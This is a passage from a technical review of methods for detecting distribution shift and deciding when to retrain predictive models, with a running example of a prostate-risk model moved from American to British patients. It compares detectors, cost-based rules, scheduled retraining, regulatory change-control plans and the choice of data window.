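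Detectron also tests one batch at a time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm for each batch, so a clinic that ran it every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. False alarms can hurt people. Ginsberg and colleagues describe a model that the test clears for two new hospitals but not for a third, whose patients may then receive worse care.

### Estimating errors with a second model

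Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt the error-tracking method to streams without outcomes. They train a second model on labelled source data to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. Substituting these estimates for the true errors works badly because the second model is not accurate enough. In their tests on tabular data, it explained at most about 30% of the variation in the errors.

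They therefore use it only to sort inputs into two groups, those with large errors and the rest. Labelled source data set the cut-offs, which must catch as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. In service, the method counts flags and tests for an increase with a confidence limit that stays valid over time. The reasoning is that

share with large errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged with small errors.

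The owner can observe the first share on the right. Measuring the second requires outcomes, so the method takes its value from the source data and assumes it is no larger after deployment.

Suppose the second model flags 8% of American men who have large errors and another 2% who have small ones, both as shares of all American men. If it flags 25% of British men, the method subtracts the 2% and infers that at least 23% of British men have large errors. It then compares this with the American 8%, allowing for sampling error.

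Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption failed only slightly in realistic tests. But if flagged men become more common and a fifth of them still have small errors, 5% of the British men are flagged wrongly instead of 2%, and only 20% are flagged correctly. The alarm is still correct here, but it overstates the increase.

The alarm would be false if the flagged men had also become easier to predict. In Sweden, men with a Gleason score of 7 became more common but were at lower risk, so a second model that flagged them could have raised a false alarm. Like Solozobov's monitors, the flags also would not change under a pure concept shift.

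For their main tests, Amoukou and colleagues created shifts by leaving most cases of some kind out of the first model's training data and then giving it such cases in service. A shift counted as harmful if the same test with true errors would have raised an alarm. Their method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply substituting estimated errors for true ones detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These conditions were favourable because the second model's training data still included labelled cases from the groups where the first was weak. Labelled cases of British men under 50 would not be available in the same way, and the American data contain few men of that age.

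The second experiment used real differences between places and years. A model for each American state was trained on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied to the other states and to later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 observations after they began, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Simple substitution detected 1%. An alarm is therefore strong evidence of harm, but the monitor missed about half of the harmful shifts, so a lack of alarms does little to show that the model is safe.

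A shift-aware model might not need a second model to estimate its errors. Amoukou and colleagues note that any number that rises with the error could be used to sort inputs by their likely error. The variance from transductive dropout is a candidate because it ranked the model's errors well in the prostate study, but nobody appears to have tried using it this way.

### WATCH

The methods described so far leave the deployed model unchanged until they raise an alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead updates the prediction intervals under mild shift, using the weighted conformal prediction described earlier, and raises an alarm when this no longer works. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. The weights can adjust for an increase in young adults, but not for patients much older than any in the training data. No weighting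 can correct for a new strain that is especially severe in children, because it changes the relation between age and risk.

WATCH runs two betting tests side by side. The input monitor scores each new input by its distance from its nearest neighbour in the earlier data, so it needs no labels and reacts only to changes in p(x). The main monitor scores how badly the model's prediction fitted the outcome, which requires labels. When the input monitor passes a threshold, WATCH starts to estimate the density ratio from the incoming inputs and uses it to weight the main monitor's p-values. From then on, the main monitor jointly tests that p(y|x) has not changed and that the estimated weights are right. If its betting wealth keeps growing even with the weights, the owner should retrain.

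The first test used data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, an American survey of health spending. The researchers fed in 3,000 cases and shifted the inputs after the 500th. The shift made the cases easier to predict, so the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals rose above the 90% goal. A standard conformal betting test still raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed its intervals, kept coverage at 90% and raised no alarm.

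The second test used CIFAR-10 photographs with added brightness.

| Photographs in the stream | Standard betting test | WATCH |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | No alarm | No alarm |
| Over half clean, the rest mildly brightened | Alarm | No alarm |
| 40% clean, the rest moderately brightened | Not reported | Reacted, but no alarm |
| 30% clean, the rest severely brightened | Not reported | Alarm |

Prinster and colleagues also compared how many observations WATCH and the error-tracking method of Podkopaev and Ramdas needed to detect a concept shift. They applied the error-tracking method to the share of intervals that missed the true value. One comparison limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The other only required false alarms to be at least 20,000 observations apart on average.

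| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Error tracking, 1% limit | WATCH, average wait | Error tracking, average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 115.8 | 536.6 | 102.1 | 111.3 |
| Bike sharing | 190.0 | 602.5 | 155.6 | 154.3 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 802.9 | 142.8 | 192.9 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast as error tracking under the strict limit, but under the looser one its advantage was small on the medical data and absent on the bike data. The standard betting test without weights was as fast as WATCH on all three datasets, so the speed comes from betting on p-values, while the weights prevent unnecessary alarms. Error tracking raises an alarm only when misses increase, whereas WATCH can also raise one when intervals are needlessly wide.

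All these delays are measured in observations with known outcomes. A clinic that waits ten years for outcomes would detect the change ten years after seeing the 116th patient after the change.

Prinster and colleagues later corrected their main theorem. The guarantee on false alarms requires independent p-values, and they had stated that the p-values were independent for any distribution as long as the weights were correct. They found the error while reviewing the theory with the help of an AI model, Claude Opus 5. In their counterexample, the third of three observations depends on the order of the first two. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but a low second one makes a low third one more likely. A bettor who noticed this could expect to gain 8.3% on the third bet even though the hypothesis was true. The corrected theorem allows each observation to depend on which values came before it,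 but not on their order. Covariate shift of the kind WATCH tests for meets this condition, so the experiments remain valid.

The version they run compares every new patient with the same fixed set of labelled cases, so the p-values are not quite independent even under covariate shift. The guarantee therefore also assumes that this set is large enough to represent the source scores exactly, which would be a mild assumption with 240,486 American records.

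WATCH also diagnoses an extreme covariate shift if both monitors react, and a concept shift if only the main monitor reacts. This fails when both shifts happen together, as they did with the Swedish patients' Gleason scores. Both monitors could have reacted there, which would have led the owner to reweight the old data by mistake.

### Checking the weights without outcomes

WATCH requires outcomes to check whether its weights are right. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (Choi, 2026) gives a more limited check that doesn't require outcomes. It tests whether a fixed set of weights makes the source inputs match the inputs now arriving.

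The owner first chooses some features, or functions of them, and a tolerance for each. For example, the average age in the weighted American data might have to be within a tenth of a standard deviation of the British average. As patients arrive, the method updates a confidence interval for each British average, and the intervals are all valid simultaneously at all times. It confirms the weights when every interval lies entirely within tolerance of the corresponding weighted American average. If any feature is actually out of tolerance, the chance of ever confirming the weights is at most a chosen level, such as 5%.

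Choi's method requires evidence for the weights before the owner relies on them, whereas a monitor for harm lets the owner treat the model as sound until there is evidence against it. If the test fails to confirm the weights, the result is inconclusive, because the weights may be wrong or there may not yet be enough patients. The owner must also fix the weights before the test begins, so a clinic that re-estimated them after every patient could not use the method as it stands.

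The tests used only simulated data. With five features and a tolerance of 0.25 standard deviations, the method confirmed exactly correct weights within 1,200 inputs in 91% of runs, after a median of 912. Tighter tolerances take much longer. By Choi's interval formula, a tolerance of 0.1 standard deviations would need more than 4,500 patients.

The result depends heavily on which features the method checks. In another simulation with 20 features, the weights corrected only the first five. The method confirmed the weights every time when it checked only those five features, but never when it checked all 20. A clinic that checked age and PSA but not stage could confirm weights that were badly wrong on stage.

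A quicker check is to multiply together the weights of the new inputs. The product is the wealth of a bettor who bets on the weighted distribution against the unweighted one. When Choi used weights that corrected only half the shift, this wealth passed 20 after a median of six inputs. These weights were better than none, but not good enough for prediction sets. In a separate simulation with a 90% coverage goal, coverage was 81.4% without weights, 83.8% with weights that corrected half the shift and 90.2% with exact weights.

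Choi also gives an alarm for shifts larger than the owner is prepared to handle. In the simulation, where drifts of up to 0.6 standard deviations in either direction were acceptable, the alarm went off in 2.1% of runs when the drift was exactly 0.6, 13.4% when it was 0.7, and every run when it was 1.0, after a median of about 40 inputs. This alarm comes closest to a label-free version of Chan and colleagues' rule, which is to retrain after the population has moved far enough. It has the same weakness, because it responds to the size of the drift in chosen directions and not to the harm the drift does.

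### What retraining can fix after an alarm

Podkopaev and Ramdas address only when an owner should consider retraining or re-evaluating a model, not how to train a new one. An alarm can have several causes, and retraining without labels corrects only some of them.

Retraining can help when p(y|x) is unchanged and the model is too simple. In the prediction-set simulation, Choi fitted a straight-line model to a curved relation. Exact weights restored the coverage of its intervals, but their average width grew from 3.66 to 5.81. Refitting the model with the same weights before calibrating it reduced the width to 3.77, with coverage still at 90%, and required no new outcomes. But the simulation used the true density ratio, which a model's owner would have to estimate, and a more flexible model would have gained less.

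Refitting cannot correct the predictions if the alarm was caused by a concept shift or by men under 50, who are rare in the source data. In either case, the model's owner needs new outcome data.

Poorly estimated weights can also cause an alarm. In one test by Prinster and colleagues, a logistic regression could not distinguish the old inputs from the new ones because no straight boundary separated them. The resulting weights were poor, and WATCH raised an alarm. When a small neural network estimated the weights for the same data, WATCH adapted and raised no alarm. The predictor did not need retraining in either case.

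Detectron may raise an alarm after 20 patients, which is far too few to re-estimate a density ratio over several features, so the model's owner would have to wait for more data before refitting. Retraining after alarms is also not reliably better than retraining on a fixed schedule, and in one trial it did worse.

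## The case for deciding by schedule or by cost

An alarm is evidence that a model has got worse, but whether to replace it also depends on how much better a new one would be and what it would cost to train, check and install. A fifth group therefore treats retraining as a budgeting problem. Some would estimate the expected loss from waiting and the cost of retraining, and retrain when the loss is greater. Others doubt that anyone can estimate the loss well enough, and would retrain on fixed dates.

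### The cost rule

Suppose the owner reviews the model at regular intervals and believes, with probability ρ, that it is stale in a way that retraining would correct. Retraining a model that was not stale wastes c_churn, which covers the work and the risk that the new version has faults. Keeping a stale model until the next review costs c_wait more than retraining it now. The expected waste is (1 − ρ)c_churn from retraining and ρc_wait from waiting, so the owner should retrain when

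ρ > c_churn / (c_churn + c_wait).

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) gives example costs of about $1,000 for each retraining and $500 for each day of stale forecasts. Retraining then pays if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. With a weekly review, keeping a stale model costs $3,500, which is $2,500 more than retraining it. That difference is c_wait, so retraining is worthwhile when the probability that the model is stale exceeds 1,000 / (1,000 + 2,500), or 29%. Using the full $3,500 as c_wait would lower the threshold to 22%, but that treats retraining as free whenever the model is stale.

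Katz recommends halving and doubling the costs to see whether the decision changes. Here, halving or doubling either cost moves the threshold for retraining to 14% or 57%. An owner who thinks the model is 70% likely to be stale should retrain in every case. At 40%, the decision depends on the cost estimates.

The rule fails if reviews are frequent. With a daily review, waiting costs $500 and retraining costs $1,000, so the owner would never retrain, even if certain that the model was stale, and the daily losses would continue. Katz (2026) acknowledges in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* that the rule looks only one period ahead and that a full solution could have a different threshold. A practical remedy is to count the loss over the whole time that the model is likely to stay stale.

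### Learning debt

Estimating ρ, or the loss from waiting, is harder. Katz runs a shadow model alongside the frozen deployed model. The shadow model keeps learning from every new labelled case but serves no predictions. Both models are Bayesian, so each has a probability distribution over its parameters. Learning debt is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, KL(shadow ‖ deployed).

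Debt grows even in a stable population, because the shadow model becomes more certain as its data accumulate. For a model that only estimates an average, with known noise, the expected debt is ½ ln(n₁/n₀) when the data grow from n₀ to n₁ cases, so it reaches 0.35 when the data double. An owner who compared raw debt with a fixed threshold would end up retraining on a schedule, whether or not the population had changed. Katz therefore simulates stable streams to estimate the normal debt for a model of each age, and measures how far the actual debt exceeds it.

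To test the idea, Katz simulated a regression with one feature over 200 periods. The relation between feature and outcome changed abruptly, drifted gradually or became noisier. Combining these three kinds of change with four shift probabilities and six retraining costs gave 72 settings. Each policy's total cost was the cost of its retrainings plus the amount by which its predictions scored worse than the shadow model's. The rival policies included retraining on a calendar with a tuned interval and CUSUM, a change detector that adds up the shadow model's lead in score and triggers retraining when the total passes a tuned limit. The table gives the number of settings in which each debt policy had a lower total cost than its rival, and its average cost relative to the rival's.

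| Policy | Against the tuned calendar | Against tuned CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain when age-corrected debt passes a tuned threshold | 72 of 72 (0.68) | 58 of 72 (0.98) |
| Predict the loss from debt and age, retrain when it exceeds the price | 67 of 72 (0.80) | 6 of 72 (1.16) |
| The same, with more signals in the prediction | 69 of 72 (0.80) | 2 of 72 (1.15) |

The debt threshold cut costs by about a third compared with the calendar, but by only 2.5% compared with CUSUM. The two policies that apply the cost rule most literally did worse than CUSUM in nearly every setting. The simulation therefore supports using a well-tuned trigger instead of a calendar more strongly than it supports calculating the cost of each decision. When Katz greatly reduced the cost of retraining, the debt threshold beat the calendar in only 48 settings and CUSUM in only 26.

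Scheduled retraining did especially badly on stable streams. It retrained the model 47 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for the debt threshold, and cost three times as much as never retraining. Its interval presumably suited the streams that did shift.

Katz adds a case from Airbnb, where a new payment policy in January 2024 changed how far ahead guests booked. The debt policy triggered retraining six weeks later, 16 weeks before the next date on the company's half-yearly calendar. Over two years, Katz puts the excess cost at 3.33 units for the debt policy and 9.33 for the calendar. This is one episode, the data are private, and Katz works for Airbnb.

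None of this transfers directly to a clinic without outcome data. Katz's simulation kept the input distribution fixed, so its results concern concept shift with fresh labels. An exact Bayesian shadow model would learn nothing from the unlabelled British inputs, so the debt would stay at zero however far those inputs shifted.

### Estimating staleness for unlabelled inputs

In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) present CARA, a method that uses a separate stream of labelled data to estimate staleness for the unlabelled inputs on which the model has to make predictions. In their example, a firm predicts house prices. If new sales show that prices of studio flats have changed but the firm's customers ask only about mansions, retraining would gain little.

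For an unlabelled input q, a model M and a set D of labelled cases, CARA estimates the staleness cost as

ψ(q, D, M) = (1/|D|) Σ sim(q, x) ℓ(M, x, y),

where the sum runs over the cases (x, y) in D, and sim(q, x) falls from 1 towards 0 as x gets further from q. Errors on labelled cases therefore count only if those cases resemble the inputs that need predictions. CARA adds up this cost over the current inputs, once with the newest labelled data and once with the data on which the model was trained, and takes the difference. The subtraction matters when inputs move into a region where the model has always been weak. The cost rises, but if the labelled data have not changed, training on them again would produce the same model.

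The cost of retraining is expressed in the same units as the staleness cost, such as the number of wrong predictions the owner would accept to avoid retraining. One version of CARA retrains when the staleness cost passes a threshold, another when the accumulated staleness cost does, and a third at a fixed interval. The owner tunes the threshold or the interval on past data.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared these policies with the best possible sequence of decisions, calculated in hindsight. They also tested two detectors that monitor the error rate but don't account for the cost of retraining. ADWIN compares older and newer stretches of recent errors, and DDM checks for a rise in the overall error rate. The table shows how far each policy's total cost exceeded the optimum, averaged over a range of retraining costs. In the first row, the inputs moved in a cycle while the labelling rule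 stayed fixed, which is pure covariate shift.

| Data | CARA, threshold | CARA, fixed interval | Never retrain | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated covariate shift | 9% | 136% | 17% | 468% | 306% |
| Electricity prices | 8% | 64% | 17% | 286% | 157% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 5% | 141% | 86% | 100% |
| Forest cover | 26% | 38% | 189% | 74% | 57% |

On the forest data, ADWIN's models were right on 80% of inputs and the CARA threshold's on 66%, but ADWIN retrained 43 times and CARA 17 times.

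The simulated covariate shift is the most relevant test for this report. With a random forest, a flexible model, never retraining gave 90% accuracy, the same as the CARA threshold. ADWIN retrained 32 times and reached 88%. Each retraining used only the newest batch, so it discarded labelled cases that were still valid. With logistic regression, which could not fit the curved boundary, never retraining gave 78% and the CARA threshold gave 85%. This fits the argument that covariate shift makes predictions stale mainly when the model is too simple.

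As it stands, CARA would not help the prostate clinic. The labelled American records never change, so the two costs it subtracts are always equal and the estimated staleness is always zero. An estimate of zero would be correct for a model trained only on the American records, but retraining a shift-aware model also uses the new British inputs, so it may produce a different model.

Under covariate shift, the owner can instead use the earlier check to estimate the loss from waiting. The check compares the weighted errors of the deployed model and a refitted one on held-out source cases. Suppose a clinic sees 500 men a month, and the weighted error rate is 14.0% for the deployed model and 13.6% for the refitted one. The refitted model would prevent two wrong predictions a month. If each wrong prediction costs $1,000 and validating a new version costs $50,000, the change would take 25 months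 to pay for itself, and the population may have shifted again by then. The owner can do this calculation without British outcomes, and for a small model the extra refit takes little computing.

### Forecasting the gain from retraining

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, object that CARA assumes the task stays equally difficult and the data hardly change. Their method, UPF, forecasts error rates directly. It fits a linear regression to a record of past models, each tested on several later periods. The regression predicts the error in period j of a model trained in period i, using i, j, the gap between them and measures of the shift. It can therefore forecast errors for models not yet trained.

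UPF then forecasts the total cost over the remaining periods if the owner retrains now or keeps the current model. Both totals are uncertain, so it compares their 95th percentiles, which favours the choice that costs less in a bad outcome. This worked better than comparing medians on five of six datasets.

Regol and colleagues tested UPF on seven datasets over a range of retraining costs. It had the lowest overall cost on six, and CARA narrowly beat it on the seventh, flight delays. UPF cost 18% less than the next best method on wildlife photographs and 5% less on electricity prices. On simulated covariate shift the margin was only 0.3%, so better timing of retraining made little difference there.

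On the electricity data, when retraining cost as much as getting a tenth of one period's predictions wrong, UPF retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy. CARA's threshold version retrained 0.33 times and reached 66%. The best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%. At nine times that cost, the best schedule had no retraining, and UPF almost never retrained.

A bound proved by Regol and colleagues also gives a quick check of whether retraining is worth considering at all. The best schedule over T periods has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, where L is the most that training on one more period's data can change the error rate in any period, and α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. With 12 monthly periods, 1,000 predictions a month and L of one percentage point, the bound falls below one if retraining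 costs more than 1,210 wrong predictions. The bound is loose. Retraining once, in month 6, could lower the error rate by at most six points in each of the seven months from then on, preventing at most 420 errors.

UPF needs outcomes for several past periods, and the tests used seven. If the American registry's cases are dated, a model could be trained on earlier patients and tested on later ones to produce such a record. This would show how quickly a model's performance declines in America, which may differ from the rate in Britain.

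### The case for fixed dates

Each of these methods depends on estimates, and a poor estimate can lead to worse timing than a fixed schedule. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) tested this in 3,933 runs on a simulated stream and two real ones, covering network intrusions and loan defaults. The relation between inputs and labels changed abruptly, gradually or back and forth. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The schedule spread these retrainings evenly. One trigger retrained when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and another when ADWIN raised an alarm.

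Dasari ran each experiment once with a model that stayed frozen between retrainings and once with a model that also took a small gradient step after every labelled case. The table gives accuracy after the change for retraining on a schedule and for never retraining.

| Data | Frozen, calendar | Frozen, never retrained | Incremental, calendar | Incremental, never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 65.8% | 50.5% | 77.1% | 77.4% |
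| Network intrusions | 84.4% | 28.7% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| Loan defaults | 70.4% | 48.9% | 70.2% | 71.5% |

With incremental updates, the choice of policy made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons, because the model had already adapted by the time any policy retrained it. On the loan data, retraining on a schedule was slightly worse than not retraining, because each new fit used a small recent sample and discarded what the model had learned.

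With a frozen model the policies differed widely. The next table gives accuracy after the change in the simulated stream.

| Policy, frozen model | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Change back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The calendar did better than the triggers by 9 to 16 percentage points under abrupt and gradual change. The triggers did better when the relation switched every 1,000 cases, because a calendar matches such switches only by chance, but that difference was not statistically significant. On the loan data, the calendar's results also varied least, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points against 7.2 for the error threshold.

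Dasari's study used immediate labels, concept shift and a linear model. An owner with only unlabelled inputs has no true labels for incremental updates and cannot run either trigger, since both depend on measuring the model's errors. The study's ranking of policies is therefore weak evidence for how they would compare under covariate shift in a clinic. Its findings on how the triggers failed and on the effects of deployment delays may still apply.

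### How triggers waste a budget

When new models entered service quickly, the error-threshold policy used up all its retrainings before the abrupt change, so its accuracy under that change was 49.3%, about the same as never retraining. Dasari had set the threshold at 27%, over a window of 200 cases, for a model whose normal error rate was about 24%. The error rate measured over 200 cases is typically off by three percentage points, so about one window in seven would exceed the threshold by chance. A sequential test that controls false alarms would have wasted fewer retrainings.

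ADWIN had the opposite fault. It needs a clear difference between older and newer errors, which gradual change never produced, so it used only 30% of its allowance.

Deployment delay affects every policy because the old model stays in service until the new one has been trained and deployed. In Dasari's simulator, no policy could start another retraining during that time. The longest delay in the main tests was 520 cases, so a calendar policy set to retrain every 500 cases missed every other date and used only about 10 of its 20 allowed retrainings. A clinic that planned to retrain every six months but took eight months to validate each version would also miss every other date.

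Even so, the long delay lowered the calendar schedule's accuracy by less than one point under abrupt and gradual change. Under abrupt change, it raised the error threshold's accuracy by 22 points, to 71.7%, because the threshold retrained less often before the change. That is about as accurate as the calendar schedule, which suggests that the threshold's main problem was how it used its allowed retrainings.

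In a dataset of 590,000 card transactions that Dasari discarded, 190 of the 428 features shifted clearly between the first half and the second, yet the model's performance did not consistently fall. An owner who retrained whenever the inputs changed would have spent money on unnecessary retraining.

### Why the calendar lost in one study and won in the other

Katz penalized each retraining, while Dasari gave each policy a fixed number of retrainings. After a false alarm, Katz's policies are penalized for one retraining but can still retrain later. In Dasari's trial, a run of early false alarms uses up the allowance before the real change. Dasari's trial also scores only accuracy, so a policy that retrains on a schedule loses nothing by using its whole allowance, whereas Katz penalizes it for every needless retraining.

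The triggers also differed in quality. Katz's signal compares the deployed model with a shadow model that sees the same cases, so a run of hard cases affects both. Katz also corrected the signal for age and tuned its threshold on simulated streams of the same kind. Dasari's threshold was applied to one model's raw error rate, and a setting that did not fire on one stream fired constantly on another.

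The timing of the change also helped Dasari's calendar. Each simulated stream changed, or began switching, exactly halfway through, so spacing the allowed retrainings evenly always left about half of them for afterwards. A calendar therefore works better when retrainings are strictly limited, the available signals are noisy and some change is nearly certain. A trigger does better when long stable periods are common and the owner has realistic data for tuning it.

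Two other comparisons support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used data on 1.35 million American loans and tested models each year from 2010 to 2018. The AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks borrowers, was 0.661 with yearly retraining, 0.641 with a triggered policy that retrained once and recalibrated twice, and 0.608 with no updates. Yearly recalibration left the AUROC at 0.608 but cut the average calibration error from 0.035 to 0.026, close to the 0.025 from yearly retraining. The triggered policy's apparent efficiency depends on thresholds that Rahman and Tabassum chose using all nine years of data, which no model owner would have in advance.

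Valli and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, trained a policy to choose between updating a flight-delay model and waiting, when labels arrive late. The policy updated about nine times, against nearly 60 for a schedule that updated every tenth batch, and scored higher on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall (0.207 against 0.172). But when delayed and punctual flights counted equally, accuracy was 50.6% for the learned policy and 50.9% for the schedule, barely better than guessing. The flight-delay model had learned almost nothing under either policy, so the comparison is weak evidence about which policy is better.

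### How often to retrain

Retraining on a schedule still requires choosing an interval. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten models on two sets of retail sales data: daily sales of 28,298 product series at Walmart and weekly sales of 15,053 products. Each model was either fully retrained on all the data so far or left unchanged.

For most models, sales forecasts stayed nearly as accurate with much less retraining. Even a year without retraining raised the error by less than 5%. On the weekly data, retraining less often than every week improved accuracy. Prediction intervals and other estimates of the range of sales lost more accuracy. On the daily data, their error rose steadily with the time between retrainings, by up to 5 or 6%. The best time between retrainings for sales forecasts was three to four weeks on the daily data and eight to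 ten weeks on the weekly data. For the range estimates, it was about two weeks on the daily data and about four weeks on the weekly data.

So uncertainty estimates needed refreshing about twice as often as the predictions. This supports updating the two separately, although Zanotti did not test recalibrating the uncertainty estimates between retrainings. Sales patterns in both datasets were fairly stable and the new data had labels, so a shift-aware model in a fast-changing population could need more frequent updates.

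Zanotti also estimated the cost of computing. For a retailer of Walmart's size, weekly retraining on the daily data would cost about $750,000 on average over the test year, and training only once about $250,000. Moving from weekly to monthly retraining saved almost 75% for simpler models such as decision trees, but sometimes less than 30% for neural networks. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025), a study of models that predict equipment failures, found that retraining frequency significantly affected energy use over a year, and recommended designing systems that need retraining less often where the business allows it.

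### The cost of checking a new version

For a clinical model, computing may be the smallest cost of retraining. The PREDICT Breast update required a large validation study, even with outcomes available. Rahman and Tabassum describe a similar burden in lending, where a sharp shift in scores may force a lender to have risk committees and regulators approve its cut-offs again. These costs belong in c_churn and can determine whether retraining is worthwhile. If replacing a model costs $50,000 and a stale one loses $500 a day, retraining pays only if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than 100 days.

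Medical regulators add to this cost when each change needs their approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of a device that uses AI include a plan for future changes in its application to sell the device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time.

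The plan has to be specific. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) lists four parts of the protocol for making changes: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the update procedure. A change still needs a new submission if it falls outside the plan or fails the plan's criteria, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the law firm Ballard Spahr. The guidance is not legally binding, and a clinic in Britain would answer to a different regulator.

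Such a plan moves part of the cost of retraining from each new version to the first application. If it cut the cost of a replacement from $50,000 to $10,000, retraining would be worth its cost after 20 days of staleness instead of 100. The plan also favours methods that an owner can describe in advance, such as a yearly refit with a fixed procedure or a threshold on a named measure. A method that adjusts its parameters after every patient is harder to specify, because nobody can list the versions it will produce.

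Evaluating performance would be the difficult part for the prostate model. Without British outcomes, its owner could test a new version only on reweighted American records, and that test would rely on the same covariate shift assumption as the retraining. If British risks had changed, as the Swedish ones did, a new version could pass the test and still be worse for the patients.

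## How much shifted data is enough

The five positions disagree first about how much new data justifies an update. Chan and colleagues would wait for "a significant amount" and give no number, while Zhang and colleagues update after a single input. The amount needed depends partly on how fast the input distribution is changing, because an owner can learn about the current population only from recent inputs. It also depends on how many labelled cases resemble the new inputs, and if none do, no amount of unlabelled data is enough.

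### The best window of recent inputs

Suppose the owner estimates the current average of one feature, such as age, from the last n patients. Measure the feature in standard deviations, and let its true average rise by D with each patient. The estimate then has two errors. Chance puts it off by about c/√n, where c is 1 for an average in these units. Drift makes it lag by about nD/2, because the patients in the window arrived, on average, n/2 patients ago. The total is

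E(n) = c/√n + nD/2.

A longer window reduces the sampling error and increases the lag. The slope of E(n) is −c/(2n^(3/2)) + D/2, which is zero when

n = (c/D)^(2/3), and the error is then (3/2) c^(2/3) D^(1/3).

| Drift per input | Best window | Sampling error | Lag | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.000001 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

The error grows as the cube root of the drift, so when the drift is a thousand times slower, the window can be a hundred times longer but the error is only ten times smaller. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for Accous has the same cube root, with the average movement per round in place of D. Statisticians often add the squares of the two errors instead, which gives a window of 126 and an error of 0.11 in the first row, and the error still grows as the cube root of the drift.

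The owner does not need to get the window exactly right. With a drift of 0.001, windows of 50 and 200 both give errors of about 0.17, compared with 0.15 for the best window, but a window of 1,000 gives 0.53.

If the average age at the invented clinic, which sees 500 men a month, rises by a tenth of a standard deviation a year, the drift is about 0.000017 per patient. The best window is then about 1,500 men, or three months, and the error is 0.04. If age were the only feature that mattered, the resulting loss of coverage would be no more than 1.5 percentage points by Lei and Candès's formula.

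The same arithmetic shows how often to refresh the estimate. Refreshing after every m inputs leaves the estimate, on average, a further mD/2 behind. Refreshing once per window therefore adds a third to the error. Refreshing ten times per window adds 3%, so with a window of 100, updating at every input is barely better than updating at every tenth. At the clinic, refreshing monthly instead of after every patient adds 11%. These results support Zhang and colleagues' case for constant adaptation only to the extent of refreshing several times per window.

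Chan and colleagues' "significant amount" can also be quantified. Under steady drift, the population takes one and a half windows to move by as much as the estimate's own error. That is 150 inputs in the first row of the table, 15,000 in the second and about 2,300 men at the clinic. Much before then, an owner cannot reliably tell the new population from the one at the last refresh.

If the population mean instead jumps once by J standard deviations and then settles, the old average is off by J standard deviations, and an average of k new inputs is typically off by 1/√k. The new average is therefore typically more accurate once k exceeds 1/J², which is 4 inputs for a jump of half a standard deviation, 100 for a tenth and 400 for a twentieth. These are minimums for estimating a single average, and estimating a density ratio over several features takes more.

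### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The formula requires D, which the owner does not know. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) solves this problem for a much more general case than a single average. It estimates how often each rule in a family of yes-or-no rules would give "yes" in the current population. The family's complexity, measured by its VC dimension ν, takes the place of c². The best window is proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3) and the error to (νΔ)^(1/3), where Δ is the largest change in the distribution from one input to the next. A family eight times as complex therefore needs a window twice as long and still has twice the error. No method can improve on this rate in general.

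Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm starts with the latest input and repeatedly doubles the window, each time comparing the estimates from the last r inputs with those from the last 2r. Doubling is safe while the two differ by no more than about four times the sampling error. A larger difference means the population must have moved, so the algorithm stops and keeps the last r inputs. It never estimates the drift. Their theorem applies to any independent observations, so the model's owner can run the algorithm on unlabelled inputs, although their two worked applications use labelled data.

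The algorithm's error is guaranteed to stay within a constant factor of the best possible, but that factor matters in practice. Suppose the drift is 0.001, the sampling error is exactly 1/√r and there is no random noise in the comparison. At r = 256, the two averages differ by 0.13 and the limit is 0.25, so the window doubles. At r = 512, they differ by 0.26 and the limit is 0.18, so the algorithm stops. A window of 512 has an error of 0.30, twice that of the best window. The constants in the proof are larger than the ones in this example, so an owner would probably do better to tune the limit on past inputs, which requires no labels.

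If nothing has changed, the algorithm keeps at least half of the data and loses almost nothing. It also handles populations that move back and forth, because the bound depends on the greatest distance between the current population and any earlier one in the window. Accous's guarantee instead counts every movement, so a small seasonal cycle that repeats for years weakens it. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) applies the same kind of comparison to data in categories, such as Gleason scores. Its algorithm estimates from the data how hard the current distribution is to learn, and it too avoids estimating the drift.

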